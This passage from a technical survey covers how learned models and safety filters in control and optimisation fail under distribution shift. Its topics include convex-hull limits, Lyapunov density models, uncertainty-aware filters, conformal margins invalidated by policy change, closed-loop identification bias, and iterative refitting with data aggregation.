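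In a small example from the paper, the true cost is (x − 1.75)², and a straight line is fitted to the cost at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. Within the ordinary hull, the line is lowest at x = 1, where it predicts a cost of 0.09 but the true cost is 0.56. The extended hull excludes this pairing of x and predicted cost, because no weighted average of the observations has such a low cost at x = 1. The optimiser then chooses x ≈ 1.37, where the predicted cost is 0.28 and the true cost is 0.14.

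Two tests measured how far the chosen decisions violated the true constraint. In the first, the optimiser minimised a sloping function inside a ball, whose boundary a neural network had learned from 1,000 noisy samples. In the second, a company set the prices of two products under a cap on total demand, with demand curves learned from 1,000 price pairs. The table gives median errors relative to the box. The enlarged hulls also admit points outside the extended hull, up to 5 or 10 percent of the search region's diameter away.

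| Limit | Violation, ball in 5 dimensions | Violation, ball in 10 dimensions | Violation, pricing | Error in the optimal value, pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Convex hull | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Extended hull | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 10.81 |
| Extended hull, enlarged by 5% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Extended hull, enlarged by 10% | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

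The ball favours the extended hull because a ball is convex, so apart from noise, any mixture of points inside it is also inside it. Zhu and Burer repeated the test with a hull that included infeasible points and saw the same trends. In the pricing problem, the ordinary hull made almost no difference because the price pairs covered the whole box evenly, which made the hull nearly the same as the box. The violations came from fitting quadratic curves to demand that follows a power law, and a limit on distance from the data cannot correct a model that is wrong even where there is data. The extended hull reduced the violation by 89 percent, but it gave an optimal value almost eleven times as far from the true one.

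A case study on avocado prices shows how much of a predicted gain can depend on extrapolation. Zhu and Burer used a demand model fitted to eight years of sales to set prices in eight regions of the United States. With only a maximum price of $2.00 as a limit, the optimiser chose that maximum in seven regions and predicted a weekly profit of $45.8 million. The prediction fell to $39.5 million with the box, $38.0 million with the convex hull and $32.5 million with the extended hull. Average revenue in a comparable past week was $31.1 million. Nobody tried the prices, so the study doesn't show how much of the drop in predicted profit came from reducing model error and how much came from ruling out prices that would have earned more.

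Hulls also become less useful as the number of variables grows. With 100 or more, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the existing ones, even if it comes from the same source. This is one reason to enlarge the hull, but the pricing test shows that even a 5 percent enlargement can cancel the benefit.

### Refitting the constraint near each candidate

Those limits leave the fitted model as it is. Dynamic Constraint Learning, the method that Öztekin and colleagues propose, also replaces the model as the search moves. It works with a fixed set of data and takes no new measurements:

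1. Start at a point that has data around it.
2. Take the data points nearest to the current point and fit models of increasing complexity until the error on held-out points stops falling. Repeat with a larger neighbourhood for as long as that lowers the error further.
3. Stop if even the best local model is too inaccurate.
4. Otherwise, find the best decision that satisfies the local model and lies in the convex hull of the data used to fit it. If there is none, allow some slack at a penalty.
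5. Move to that decision and return to step 2, until the steps become very small or the iterations run out.

In the three-variable problem above, the local method ran for 30 iterations on the same 100 data points. Its largest violation was 974, compared with 32,293 for the single polynomial. This comparison does not show how much the refitting contributed, because the local method also confined each step to a hull, while the single polynomial apparently had no such limit.

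The local results also show that a low test error does not guarantee that a point meets the true constraint. Of the 30 points, 24 broke it. Öztekin and colleagues regard the local model as fairly reliable when its relative test error is below 0.15, as it was at 16 points. Ten of those broke the constraint, nine by less than 1 and one by 5.2. The point with the lowest test error, 0.018, broke it by 1.0. Another point was feasible and very close to the true solution, but its test error was higher, at 0.045, so someone without access to the true constraint would have had no reason to prefer it.

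Violations are common here because the optimiser pushes each decision to the edge of what the local model allows, which leaves no margin for error in the model. Öztekin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding error bounds to the learned constraint in future work. They also applied the method to food baskets and concrete mixtures, where its simpler models gave solutions that cost about the same as a global model's. The true palatability of those baskets and strength of those mixtures are unknown.

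Classical trust-region methods, by contrast, evaluate the true function after each step, compare the result with the prediction, and shrink the region if the prediction was poor. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, measured the value of such a check on 117 unconstrained problems. Their base method solved 67 of them to high accuracy. It solved 84 when a neural network proposed extra steps and the method kept only those that improved the true objective. It solved 65 when the network's gradient replaced the measured one without a check. A stronger base method did not benefit, solving 88 problems alone and 86 with the network. A concrete maker can run this kind of check by casting a sample and breaking it, but a robot cannot check a movement this way before making it.

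### Staying near the data over many steps

An action that is common in the data can lead a controller to a state where every available action is rare. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, construct an example on a line of whole numbers. The system starts at 0 and earns reward by moving right. The data contain trips to the right and to the left, both H steps long. At the right end, the data contain many different actions, each very rare, while at the left end they contain many cases of standing still. A planner that looks H steps ahead and requires every step to be common in the data goes right. On the way, the only common action is to continue, and at the right end no action is common. The planner fails even though it has the exact dynamics and the exact density of the data. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because a data set of this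 kind exists for every H.

The control barrier functions described earlier deal with the same difficulty for physical limits, by excluding states from which a violation is inevitable. A Lyapunov density model applies that idea to the data. Let P(x,u) be the density of the training data at state x and action u, which is high where similar cases are common. The model assigns to each state and action the value

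G(x,u) = min over future actions of the max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(x(t),u(t))

A high value of −log P means a low density, so G measures how low the density will get even if the controller chooses its later actions as well as possible. The controller may take only actions with G(x,u) ≤ −log c, where c is the lowest density that the designer accepts. If G is exact, after each such action there will always be a next action that also meets the condition.

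To calculate G, one starts with −log P and repeatedly applies the update

G(x,u) ← max{ −log P(x,u), min over u′ of G(f(x,u),u′) }

Suppose the minimum allowed density c is 0.05 and the controller can choose between two actions. Action A has a density of 0.20 but leads to a state where the best available action has a density of 0.01. Action B has a density of 0.10 and leads to a state where the system can remain at 0.10. A limit on the current density alone allows both actions. After one update, the value of A corresponds to 0.01 and that of B to 0.10, so only B is still allowed.

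How much freedom this leaves depends on which actions are in the data. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outward unless something pushes it back. When the data came from small random actions, the system could remain at a high data density only in a small area around the centre. When the data came from a noisy stabilising controller, the system could do so in most of the dense region, because the data included the actions needed to stay there.

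The practical version uses neural networks to learn both the density and G from recorded transitions. Kang and colleagues tested it on a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient whose blood glucose had to stay near a target. The planner used a dynamics model fitted to a fixed data set, and it rarely succeeded without any limit. Limiting either the current density or the disagreement between several models helped, but the Lyapunov density model gave the best results on all three tasks. The outcome depended heavily on the threshold. The hopper fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one.

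These results use the best of many thresholds tried, and a real system may not allow that much trial and error. The guarantee also covers only data density. The model's predictions can still be inaccurate where data are plentiful, and if the data include many crashes, a crash counts as familiar. A system with physical limits therefore needs its ordinary safety constraint as well.

### Uncertainty as a second kind of failure

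Later work on robots that steer by camera combines the two requirements in one filter. The latent safety filters described earlier use a learned value function to estimate whether the robot can still avoid failure. This function is trained entirely on futures the world model predicts, so errors in the model carry over into the filter. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, demonstrate this problem with a simulated car. The training data contained no drives into one of the obstacles. When the world model predicted such a drive, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place, and the filter would have classed the action as safe.

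To address this, the researchers treat an unreliable prediction as a failure. They measure epistemic uncertainty by how much several networks disagree when predicting the next latent state, and set a threshold from the disagreement on held-out trajectories. A step counts as a failure if the robot visibly fails or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. They then train the value function to predict future failures of both kinds, so the filter also rejects actions that would later force the robot into unfamiliar situations. When it rejects an action, a fallback policy that maximises the same value function takes over.

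The method measures disagreement about the whole transition rather than the familiarity of the predicted state. This difference matters in the jumping car example, because the state after the jump looked ordinary. In a test where the training data contained only safe drives, a filter based on the density of the predicted state recognised 56 percent of unsafe states. Including the action in the density raised this to 87 percent, and using the disagreement measure raised it to 95 percent. The threshold was just as important, since raising it by 0.3 reduced the disagreement measure's detection rate from 95 to 43 percent.

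In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each filter:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
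| With total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter based on total uncertainty, which also counts randomness, had the fewest failures, but it overrode half of all actions and left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished. A filter using only epistemic uncertainty was a much better compromise, although one trial in five still failed. The team also used the filter on a real arm that played Jenga. When they replayed 50 recorded sequences that had made the tower collapse, the uncertainty-aware filter led to fewer collapses than the ordinary one.

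Calibrating the threshold limits how often the filter raises a false alarm on transitions like those in the data. It does not guarantee that the filter will recognise an unfamiliar transition, because the calibration data by definition contains none. Seo and colleagues add that predictions can be wrong in familiar situations too, and that the networks that measure disagreement are separate from the world model and may not reflect its errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing each prediction with what the robot then observes and making the filter more cautious when the errors grow.

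### The price of staying near the data

All these limits exclude unfamiliar actions, including many safe ones, as with the hopper that stands still and the arm that runs out of time. The exclusion can be permanent, because a system that stays near its data doesn't collect the observations that would make new actions familiar. Seo and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty estimate to guide exploration, but exploring means entering the states that the filter is supposed to prevent.

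Choosing how strict to make a limit is also hard. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that the parameter controlling a limit's strictness usually has no meaning of its own, so one has to try many values and measure the resulting risk. The hull tests support this, since the same 5 percent enlargement gave a median violation of zero in the ball problem but made the limit useless in the pricing problem.

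The optimiser can select errors in the limit just as it selects errors in the model. If a planner compares 100 unfamiliar plans using a noisy estimate of familiarity, some will look familiar by chance, and the planner will choose among those. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) acknowledges that a learned density model can fail on inputs unlike its training data, which are the inputs it is needed for. The paper's practical algorithm includes a correction against overrating the familiarity of unseen actions. The paper also proves that a version of its guarantee still holds when the learned function has errors, but the guarantee weakens as those errors grow and, if the algorithm uses discounting, as the system runs for longer.

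## How a new policy invalidates the model and its margin

To set a margin, engineers usually run a controller, record the model's prediction errors, and choose a value that covers most of them. A filter then uses that margin and changes what the system does. The model's errors may be larger for the new states and actions than for the recorded ones, even though the machine and the model have not changed.

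### A margin that depends on itself

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as a circular dependence. The margin determines which actions the filter allows, and those actions determine which states the system visits. The states and actions together determine the residuals that the margin has to cover.

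Suppose an engineer collects data from the cart with pushes of at most 0.3. Each residual is 0.2 times the push, as before, so none exceeds 0.06, and a margin of 0.06 covers every error in the data. When the cart is at x = 9 and the policy proposes u = 2, the filter reduces the push to u = 0.94, which gives a predicted position of 9.94. That push is more than three times as large as any in the data. Its residual is 0.19, so the cart reaches 10.13.

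Recording more pushes of the same size would not help, because the largest residual would still be 0.06. At x = 9, a margin m allows a push of up to 1 − m, which has a residual of 0.2(1 − m). The margin is large enough only if m ≥ 0.2(1 − m), which means m ≥ 1/6. With m = 1/6, the filter allows a push of 5/6 and the cart stops at 10. To find this margin from the original data, the engineer would have to assume that the residual keeps growing in proportion to the push.

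Conformal prediction, a common way to set margins, has the same weakness. It uses a quantile of past errors as a bound and guarantees that the next error will stay below it with a chosen probability. The guarantee requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Repeated runs of one policy from random starting states meet this condition. But a policy that uses the margin can't run until calibration has set it, so the calibration runs have to come from a different policy.

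### How a margin can make a safe system unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues constructed an example in which the guarantee fails completely. The state x is a single number that must stay at or above 0, so h(x) = x, and each run starts at a random point between 0 and 1. Time is continuous, and ẋ is the rate at which x changes:

- surrogate model: ẋ = u
- true dynamics: ẋ = −(1 + x)u

A positive input raises x in the model but lowers it in the real system. The model's error, the difference between the two rates, is (2 + x)|u|.

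The calibration policy applies the constant input u = −u₀, here −0.3, for T = 2 units of time. The true state is then x(t) = (1 + x(0))e^(u₀t) − 1, which rises away from the limit, so every run is safe. The error grows with x and is therefore largest at the end of the run:

largest error = u₀[1 + (1 + x(0))e^(u₀T)]

Depending on the starting point, this is between 0.85 and 1.39, and all values in that range are equally likely. To cover 90 percent of runs, so that a share α = 0.1 remains uncovered, the margin must be

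r = u₀[1 + (2 − α)e^(u₀T)] ≈ 1.34

The filter then uses this margin in the continuous-time barrier condition, which requires the predicted rate of change of h, plus γh, to be at least r. Since the model predicts ẋ = u, the condition becomes u ≥ r − γx, or u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x with γ = 0.5. The policy still proposes −0.3, which fails the condition for every x between 0 and 1, so the filter replaces it with u = 1.34 − 0.5x.

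| Between x = 0 and x = 1 | Calibration policy | Filtered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.3 | 0.84 to 1.34 |
| Predicted rate of change of x | −0.3 | +0.84 to +1.34 |
| True rate of change of x | +0.3 to +0.6 | −1.34 to −1.69 |
| Largest error over the whole run | 0.85 to 1.39 | about 2.7 |
| Runs that stay safe | all | none |

According to the model, the filter moves the state away from the limit, but in the real system it drives the state across the limit. The error exceeds the margin from the start. From x = 1, the state reaches 0 after about 0.63 units of time, and it gets there sooner from lower starting points, so every run leaves the safe set well before the end.

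A larger margin would make things worse here because it increases the push and with it the error, whereas for the cart it reduces both. The same filter with no margin would have been safe, because it would never have applied a positive input while x was at or above 0, so x could not have fallen.

This is an extreme case, and a single test push would have revealed the wrong sign. Reusing a margin from one early calibration did less harm in simulations by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. It worked well on a pendulum task that earlier researchers had chosen to demonstrate such a margin. In a maze with 17 round obstacles, the margin covered the model error in only 66.8 percent of runs instead of the intended 90 percent. The safety guarantee therefore no longer held, but every run stayed safe.

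### Coverage in the Koopman study

The most detailed measurements come from Kushwaha and Biron, whose filter uses a Koopman model, which is linear in an enlarged set of coordinates. They collected data for the simulated quadrotors and running robots by running a trained policy (the collection policy) with a small random change added to each action. They fitted the model to these data and set each margin to cover 95 percent of the projected residuals on held-out episodes. They then recorded episodes of the policies produced by reinforcement learning and counted how often the residuals stayed within those margins.

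Coverage was 94 to 96 percent on fresh episodes of the collection policy, which confirms that the calibration worked, but it was far lower on the other policies. The table also includes a repeat of the procedure with larger random changes to the collection policy's actions. These changes had a standard deviation of 0.3 in normalised units, compared with 0.02 to 0.05 in the original procedure.

| Task | Median coverage, small changes | Lowest, small changes | Median coverage, large changes | Lowest, large changes |
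|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, holding position | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| Quadrotor 2D, path following | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| Quadrotor 3D, holding position | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| Quadrotor 3D, path following | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker, speed limit | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 18% | 0.2% | 53% | 2% |

With the small changes, coverage fell as a policy's actions moved away from those the collection policy would have taken in the same states. The rank correlation between this deviation and coverage was −0.90 for the 2D quadrotor holding its position and −0.80 for the 3D one. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a policy with more deviation always had lower coverage.

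Low coverage shows that the 95 percent figure from calibration gives almost no information about the new policy. The system may still have stayed within its limits, because the surplus can absorb an error. An earlier version of the study included safety theorems based on conformal prediction. Kushwaha and Biron dropped them because the theorems assumed exchangeability between calibration and use, and changing the policy breaks that assumption.

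### How feedback hides the effect of an action

When a controller sets its actions based on the state, a model fitted to the resulting data may be unable to separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state.

Suppose a controller drives the cart back to x = 0 by applying u = −0.5x at every step. The true rule is x(t+1) = x + 1.2u, so the next position in the data is always 0.4x. An engineer who fits the model x(t+1) = ax + bu can choose any pair of numbers for which a − 0.5b = 0.4:

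| a | b | Fit to the recorded steps | Prediction for x = 1 and u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | exact | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | exact | 0.4 |
| 0 | −0.8 | exact | −0.8 |

Only the first row is the true rule. In the second, pushing has no effect, and in the third, a push to the right moves the cart left. All three would fit held-out data from the same controller equally well. Pelckmans (2010) works through this kind of case in lecture notes on system identification, which is the fitting of dynamic models to data. The values of a and b have a unique solution if and only if the feedback gain changes during the experiment. If the controller also applies u = −0.2x for a while, the next position on those steps is 0.76x, and only a = 1 and b = 1.2 fit both sets of steps.

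Another solution is excitation, which means deliberately adding variation to the actions that is independent of the state. In the quadrotor data, this random variation had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with about 0.11 for the actions as a whole, so only about 3 percent of the variance in the actions, (0.02/0.11)², was independent of the state. A model can get the effect of such small variations badly wrong without adding much to its total error. Its state-dependent terms make up for the mistake as long as the actions follow the collection policy.

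This is how the quadrotor model mentioned earlier came to have the wrong sign for the gain of one of its four motors while its coverage on the collection policy stayed close to 95 percent. The gains determine which way the filter changes an action, so a gain with the wrong sign may cause it to correct that motor in the harmful direction, as in the example of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues.

Disturbances can cause a separate bias. Suppose a wind blows the cart to the right for several steps and the controller responds by pushing left. If the cart still drifts right until the wind drops, the data will contain many leftward pushes followed by rightward movement. If the model has no information about the wind, the fit attributes part of that movement to the pushes. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) distinguishes this error, which is already in the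 model before deployment, from the shift that occurs when the learned component starts to act.

There are several ways to reduce the bias:

- *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) splits the measured input into the controller's feedback and a known random signal that the engineer adds. Only the added signal is independent of the disturbances, so the method uses it to isolate the input's effect.
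- *Closed-Loop Koopman Operator Approximation* (2023) fits a model of the controller and the machine together. It treats the target that the engineer gives the controller as the input, instead of the controller's output. The paper adds that the bias is sometimes too small to justify the extra work.
- *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) also works from the external signal. For nonlinear systems this makes the bias smaller without removing it. Fitting directly to the measured inputs and outputs can require a correct model of the noise.

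Direct fitting can still give correct estimates from data collected under feedback. In *Identification of processes in closed loop* (1977), Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström showed that this holds in a number of cases, and that the best experiment may even require feedback. In many applications, data can only be collected with the controller running. Lippi gives the example of a humanoid robot, which would fall over if researchers switched off its balance controller. But a controller that keeps the robot very steady also produces data with little variation, a conflict that Lippi calls the "identifiability trap". To get more varied data, researchers have to disturb the system that the controller is meant to keep steady.

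### Three attempts at a repair

To see what would restore coverage, Kushwaha and Biron tested three changes on quadrotors that had to hold their position. They scored each change on the same flights, recorded with the filter off so that every action came from the policy.

When they increased the random changes from 0.02 to 0.3 and refitted the model, the gain errors fell to −0.1 percent for the 2D quadrotor and to between −25 and +12 percent for the 3D one. On the policies furthest from the collection policy, coverage rose from 0–4 percent to 18–96 percent in 2D and from 17–52 percent to 83–98 percent in 3D. The 2D margins also shrank. Coverage still fell with distance from the collection policy, but less consistently (rank correlations of −0.65 and −0.46).

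They also tried keeping the old model and recalculating only the margins, using flights of a policy far from the collection policy. This restored coverage, but only with the 5 to 13 times larger margins described earlier. In one case, the margin alone was larger than the largest altitude correction the motors could make, so the filter would often have to use slack. Recalibration correctly measured how inaccurate the model was, but the resulting margins were too large for the motors.

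In the third test, a new model fitted to the far policy's own flights covered 96 percent of residuals on held-out flights of that policy. The chosen coordinates are therefore good enough to describe the quadrotor in that region. However, the first model also had good coverage on the policy that collected its data, so this result does not show how the new model would perform if the policy changed again.

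Stronger excitation makes the vehicle more likely to go out of control during data collection. In one such episode, the heading angle crossed from π to −π, which appeared in the data as a jump of 6.15 radians. This one transition distorted the entire fit until Kushwaha and Biron treated the angle as a position on a circle. For the final models, they made this correction, separated the fitting and calibration data by episode, and gave the 3D model additional coordinates for rotation. The improvement in the table therefore reflects these changes as well as the stronger excitation. Refitting the models on two more datasets gave similar median coverage, between 88 and 99 percent for the quadrotors.

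Excitation was not enough for the running robots. Median coverage was 64 percent for Walker and 53 percent for HalfCheetah, and it ranged from 53 to 70 percent across all three datasets. Kushwaha and Biron attribute this to the model's coordinates, which poorly describe contact between the feet and the ground. The lowest values came from policies that drove the motors to their limits.

These robots run close to their speed limit, so here the missing coverage led to real violations. When the margins stayed fixed at their calibrated values throughout training, Walker exceeded the limit on 31.9 percent of steps and HalfCheetah on 72.3 percent. The low violation rates reported earlier come from runs in which the margin rose after each residual that exceeded it and fell slightly after each one that did not.

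A change of policy does little harm if the model has the right structure. In two navigation tasks, a robot pushes in the direction it is facing and uses a second input to turn. Kushwaha and Biron built this dependence on heading into the model. The margins then covered 97 to 99.9 percent of residuals, even on policies whose actions differed strongly from those of the policy that collected the data. Good coverage did not make the robot safe in one of these tasks, where the filter failed because the robot could not correct its path in a single step.

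### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift can have several causes, which need different remedies. One way to tell the causes apart is to run the old policy again and compare the errors with the original ones.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Errors when the old policy runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-induced shift | the states visited and the actions taken | as before |
| Changed environment | the true dynamics | different |
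| Other agents react to the policy | the behaviour of those agents | as before, unless the agents have learned in the meantime |

Kushwaha and Biron effectively made this comparison when they measured 94 to 96 percent coverage on fresh episodes of the collection policy. The simulator had not changed, so the change of policy must have caused the lower coverage on other policies.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, isolated policy-induced shift on data from a physical robot arm. They used an unchanged published model that predicts the features of the next camera image, and 192 recorded transitions in which the arm picked up, pushed or folded things. They calibrated a 90 percent error bound on samples that favoured small movements and tested it on samples that favoured large ones. As the difference between the samples grew, the share of errors within the bound fell from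 90.2 percent to 81.6, 69.0 and finally 55.0 percent. The model's error tended to be larger for larger movements (correlation 0.80), so changing the mix of movements was enough to invalidate the bound. No robot ran a new policy in this test, so it does not include the new states that a different policy would have reached.

When the dynamics stay the same, the old errors are still useful. Mittal and Gupta weighted each calibration case by how much more often it occurs under the new policy than under the old one. This raised coverage in the hardest test from 55.0 to 91.0 percent. The weight has two parts, one for how often the policy visits a state and one for how likely it is to choose the action there. The method requires the old data to contain every kind of case that the new policy produces. It would fail for the cart, because no weighting of pushes up to 0.3 gives the error of a push of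 0.94. Weighting also reduces the amount of usable data. In the hardest test, 500 weighted cases carried about as much information as 73 unweighted ones.

If the environment changes, reweighting old errors does not help, because the same state and action now lead to a different result. The quadrotor with 5 percent extra weight was one example. In another, Kushwaha and Biron delayed every action by one step in a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart. With the same policy and filter, between 93 and 100 percent of episodes became unsafe, even when the filter used an accurate model of the undelayed system.

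The case is less clear-cut when other agents react to the policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* gives the example of a car and a pedestrian. An engineer records how pedestrians cross in front of a slow car and calibrates a safety distance on the errors in their predicted paths. If the new policy makes the car accelerate, pedestrians may stop or hurry, and the recorded errors no longer apply.

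Adding a margin can itself make the margin invalid. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) considers a vehicle that first drives with no allowance for prediction error while other vehicles respond to it. Its engineers use the recorded errors to calibrate a margin, and the vehicle then keeps a greater distance. The other vehicles change their paths in response, so the margin may no longer match the prediction errors. Binny and Dixit call this "endogenous distribution shift" and relate it to performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Like Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, they propose updating the margin in rounds as the policy changes.

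Whether such a case counts as a change in the environment depends on the model's inputs. If a model predicts a pedestrian's path only from the pedestrian's past positions, a more aggressive car seems to change how pedestrians behave. If the model also uses the car's position, speed and action, the rule it has to learn can stay the same, and only the situations differ. Reweighting may then work again, as long as the data include cars that drove in the new way.

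## Refitting the model on data from the current policy

If a model is unreliable for the states and actions that a new policy produces, an obvious remedy is to record what happens under that policy and fit the model again. The new model changes the policy, which changes the data, so engineers usually repeat the procedure in a loop:

1. Run the current policy, with its filter, on the real system.
2. Record each state, action and next state.
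3. Add these transitions to the existing data.
4. Refit the model to all the data.
5. Recompute the policy or the filter with the new model.
6. Return to step 1.

On the cart, one round of refitting is enough to remove the violation. Suppose the first gain of 1.0 was an engineer's guess. The push of 1 takes the cart from 9 to 10.2, so refitting corrects the gain to its true value of 1.2. The largest push the filter allows then falls to 1/1.2, or about 0.833, which takes the cart to exactly 10.0.

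The loop works this quickly because the model has the right form and only one unknown, which a single observation determines. Most models have the wrong form somewhere. Even here, the cart had to violate its limit once to supply that observation.

### What data aggregation guarantees

Control engineers were using such loops long before Ross and Bagnell (2012) proved a guarantee for one in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. "Agnostic" means the true system need not be among the models considered.

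They first analysed the one-off alternative, which they call Batch. It samples states and actions from a fixed exploration distribution, fits a model, and computes a policy π̂ that is as good as possible according to that model. Compared with any other policy π, the extra cost of π̂ in the real system is at most

solver error + ½ · [c(π̂) + c(π)] · H · (average model error on the exploration data)

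The solver error is the amount by which π̂ falls short of π on the learned model. The factor H grows with the planning horizon. The mismatch c(π) is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π produces a pair to how often that pair appears in the exploration data.

The term c(π) is unavoidable, because no method can compete with a policy whose typical situations are missing from the data. The problem is c(π̂), because nobody knows π̂ when collecting the data. Suppose one kind of situation makes up 0.1 percent of the exploration data, and the model is wrong in all of those cases and right everywhere else, so its measured error rate is 0.1 percent. If the model underestimates the cost of that situation, the best policy according to the model, π̂, may spend half its time there. The error rate under π̂ is then 50 percent, 500 times the measured rate.

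Ross and Bagnell's loop adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an earlier algorithm for learning by imitation. In every round, half of the new transitions come from the exploration distribution and half from the current policy. In the example, the neglected situation then makes up about 25 percent of the new data, so a model that is wrong there no longer has a low error. The bound becomes

average solver error + c(π) · H · (ε_model + ε_regret)

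Here ε_model is the lowest average error that any single model in the chosen class achieves on all the data. The regret, ε_regret, is how much worse the sequence of fitted models did than that single model, and it tends to zero for a suitable learning algorithm. The term c(π̂) drops out because the current policy supplies half the data, so the error under that policy is at most twice the error on the mixture.

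This guarantee requires that the exploration data cover what a good policy would do, that the planner find nearly optimal policies for the models it receives, and that some model in the class have a low error on the combined data. If no model does, the loop may fail, but the high error at least reveals the problem, whereas Batch can fail with a low training error.

The bound applies to the average policy over all rounds, and therefore to the best one. Ross and Bagnell found that the last policy often does equally well, but they can guarantee this only if successive policies start producing similar data. The bound is on expected total cost, so if each violation counts as a cost, it limits the expected number of violations, with later ones counting for less. It does not guarantee that any particular round is safe, including the first.

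The experiments used a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In one task, the helicopter had to hover in strong noise, either without delay or with a one-step delay that the linear model could not represent. Exploration data came from random changes around the desired trajectory, an expert controller, or the same controller with added noise. In each case, Batch performed well with only one of the three sources. DAgger performed well with all of them and eventually outperformed the expert. An older version of the loop used expert data only in the first round, and its performance improved and then levelled off because it collected no exploration data later. During training, the researchers stopped any run that strayed too far from hovering. Straying that far is harmless in a simulator, but with a real helicopter, stopping at that point may be too late.

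### Learning only the error in the barrier

A filter based on a control barrier function needs to know how fast h will change, and it can ignore errors that do not affect h. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, therefore kept an engineer's model and learned only a correction to this rate:

true rate of change of h = modelled rate + b(x) + a(x)ᵀu

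The term b(x) corrects errors that do not depend on the action, and a(x) corrects the effect of the action. For the cart, the equivalent correction for one step is −0.2u. If the cart is also on a slope that carries it 0.1 further each step, b is −0.1. *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) had already used this approach on a simulated Segway, for stability instead of safety.

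In each round, or episode, the system runs from a new starting state. The method calculates the actual rate of change of h from the recording, adds it to the data from all previous episodes, and refits two neural networks for a and b. The next controller is a weighted average of the original controller and the one that uses the corrected rate. The weight on the corrected controller starts low and rises, which limits how quickly the system moves into states where the networks may be inaccurate.

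The method assumes that a barrier function valid for the engineer's model is also valid for the real machine. This usually holds if the machine can influence h in the way the model describes.

In simulation, Taylor and colleagues changed the Segway's mass and electrical properties by up to 15 percent without changing the controller's model. The original controller let the Segway tip beyond its limit, but after ten episodes the corrected controller kept it within the limit. On a real Segway with a limit on how fast it could tip, h again fell below zero with the original controller and stayed above zero with the corrected one. For this hardware test, the team ran three episodes with the original controller, fitted the correction once, and then gave it full weight, instead of running the full loop. One refit helped on that course, but the team did not test further rounds on the hardware.

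Taylor and colleagues' 2020 result on projected errors, described earlier, implies that if the filter lets h shrink at a rate of at most k·h and the projected error never exceeds δ, a system that starts in the safe set keeps h at or above −δ/k. They found that learning reduced the largest projected error in both simulation and hardware, which raised this lower bound. However, they measured δ along a completed run, and the theorem requires a bound at every state, so their measurements describe how safe that run was without guaranteeing that the next one will be safe.

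Later work also learns the components that this method took as given. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the dynamics, the nominal controller and the barrier function. In simulated racing, a conventional barrier filter designed for a simpler vehicle model was unsafe in 29 to 35 percent of episodes. A planner without a filter was unsafe on 12 of 200 new track layouts, and adding the learned filter reduced that to none. The paper's error bound depends on how much the action can still affect the barrier, so a learned filter, too, helps less when actuation authority is low.

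### Using predicted data to save real data

A robot may need millions of steps to learn a policy, and each step on the real system could violate a constraint. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) reduced the number of real steps by training the policy largely on trajectories that a learned model generates. Their constraint limits the policy's expected total cost, where costs represent unsafe behaviour.

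They first derived how far the model's estimate of a change in total cost can be from the true change. The difference is at most 4δε/(1 − γ), where

ε = ε_π·ε_m + γ/(1 − γ) · (ε_π² + 2·ε_π·ε_m)

Here ε_π is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, ε_m is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, and δ is the largest amount by which one step can change the predicted total cost. If the policy does not change, ε_π is zero and so is the difference, however large the model's error is. This matches the Koopman study, where coverage held for the policy that collected the data but fell for policies that behaved differently.

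The bound is too loose to use directly. With γ = 0.99, a policy change of 0.01 and a model error of 0.05, it allows a difference of about 44δ. Zanger and colleagues therefore replaced the largest errors with averages and estimated the model's error from the disagreement among several neural networks. The algorithm mixes more real data into training when average disagreement rises, and it ends each predicted trajectory once the disagreement along it adds up to a set limit. After each policy update, the robot collects new data and the networks train on them.

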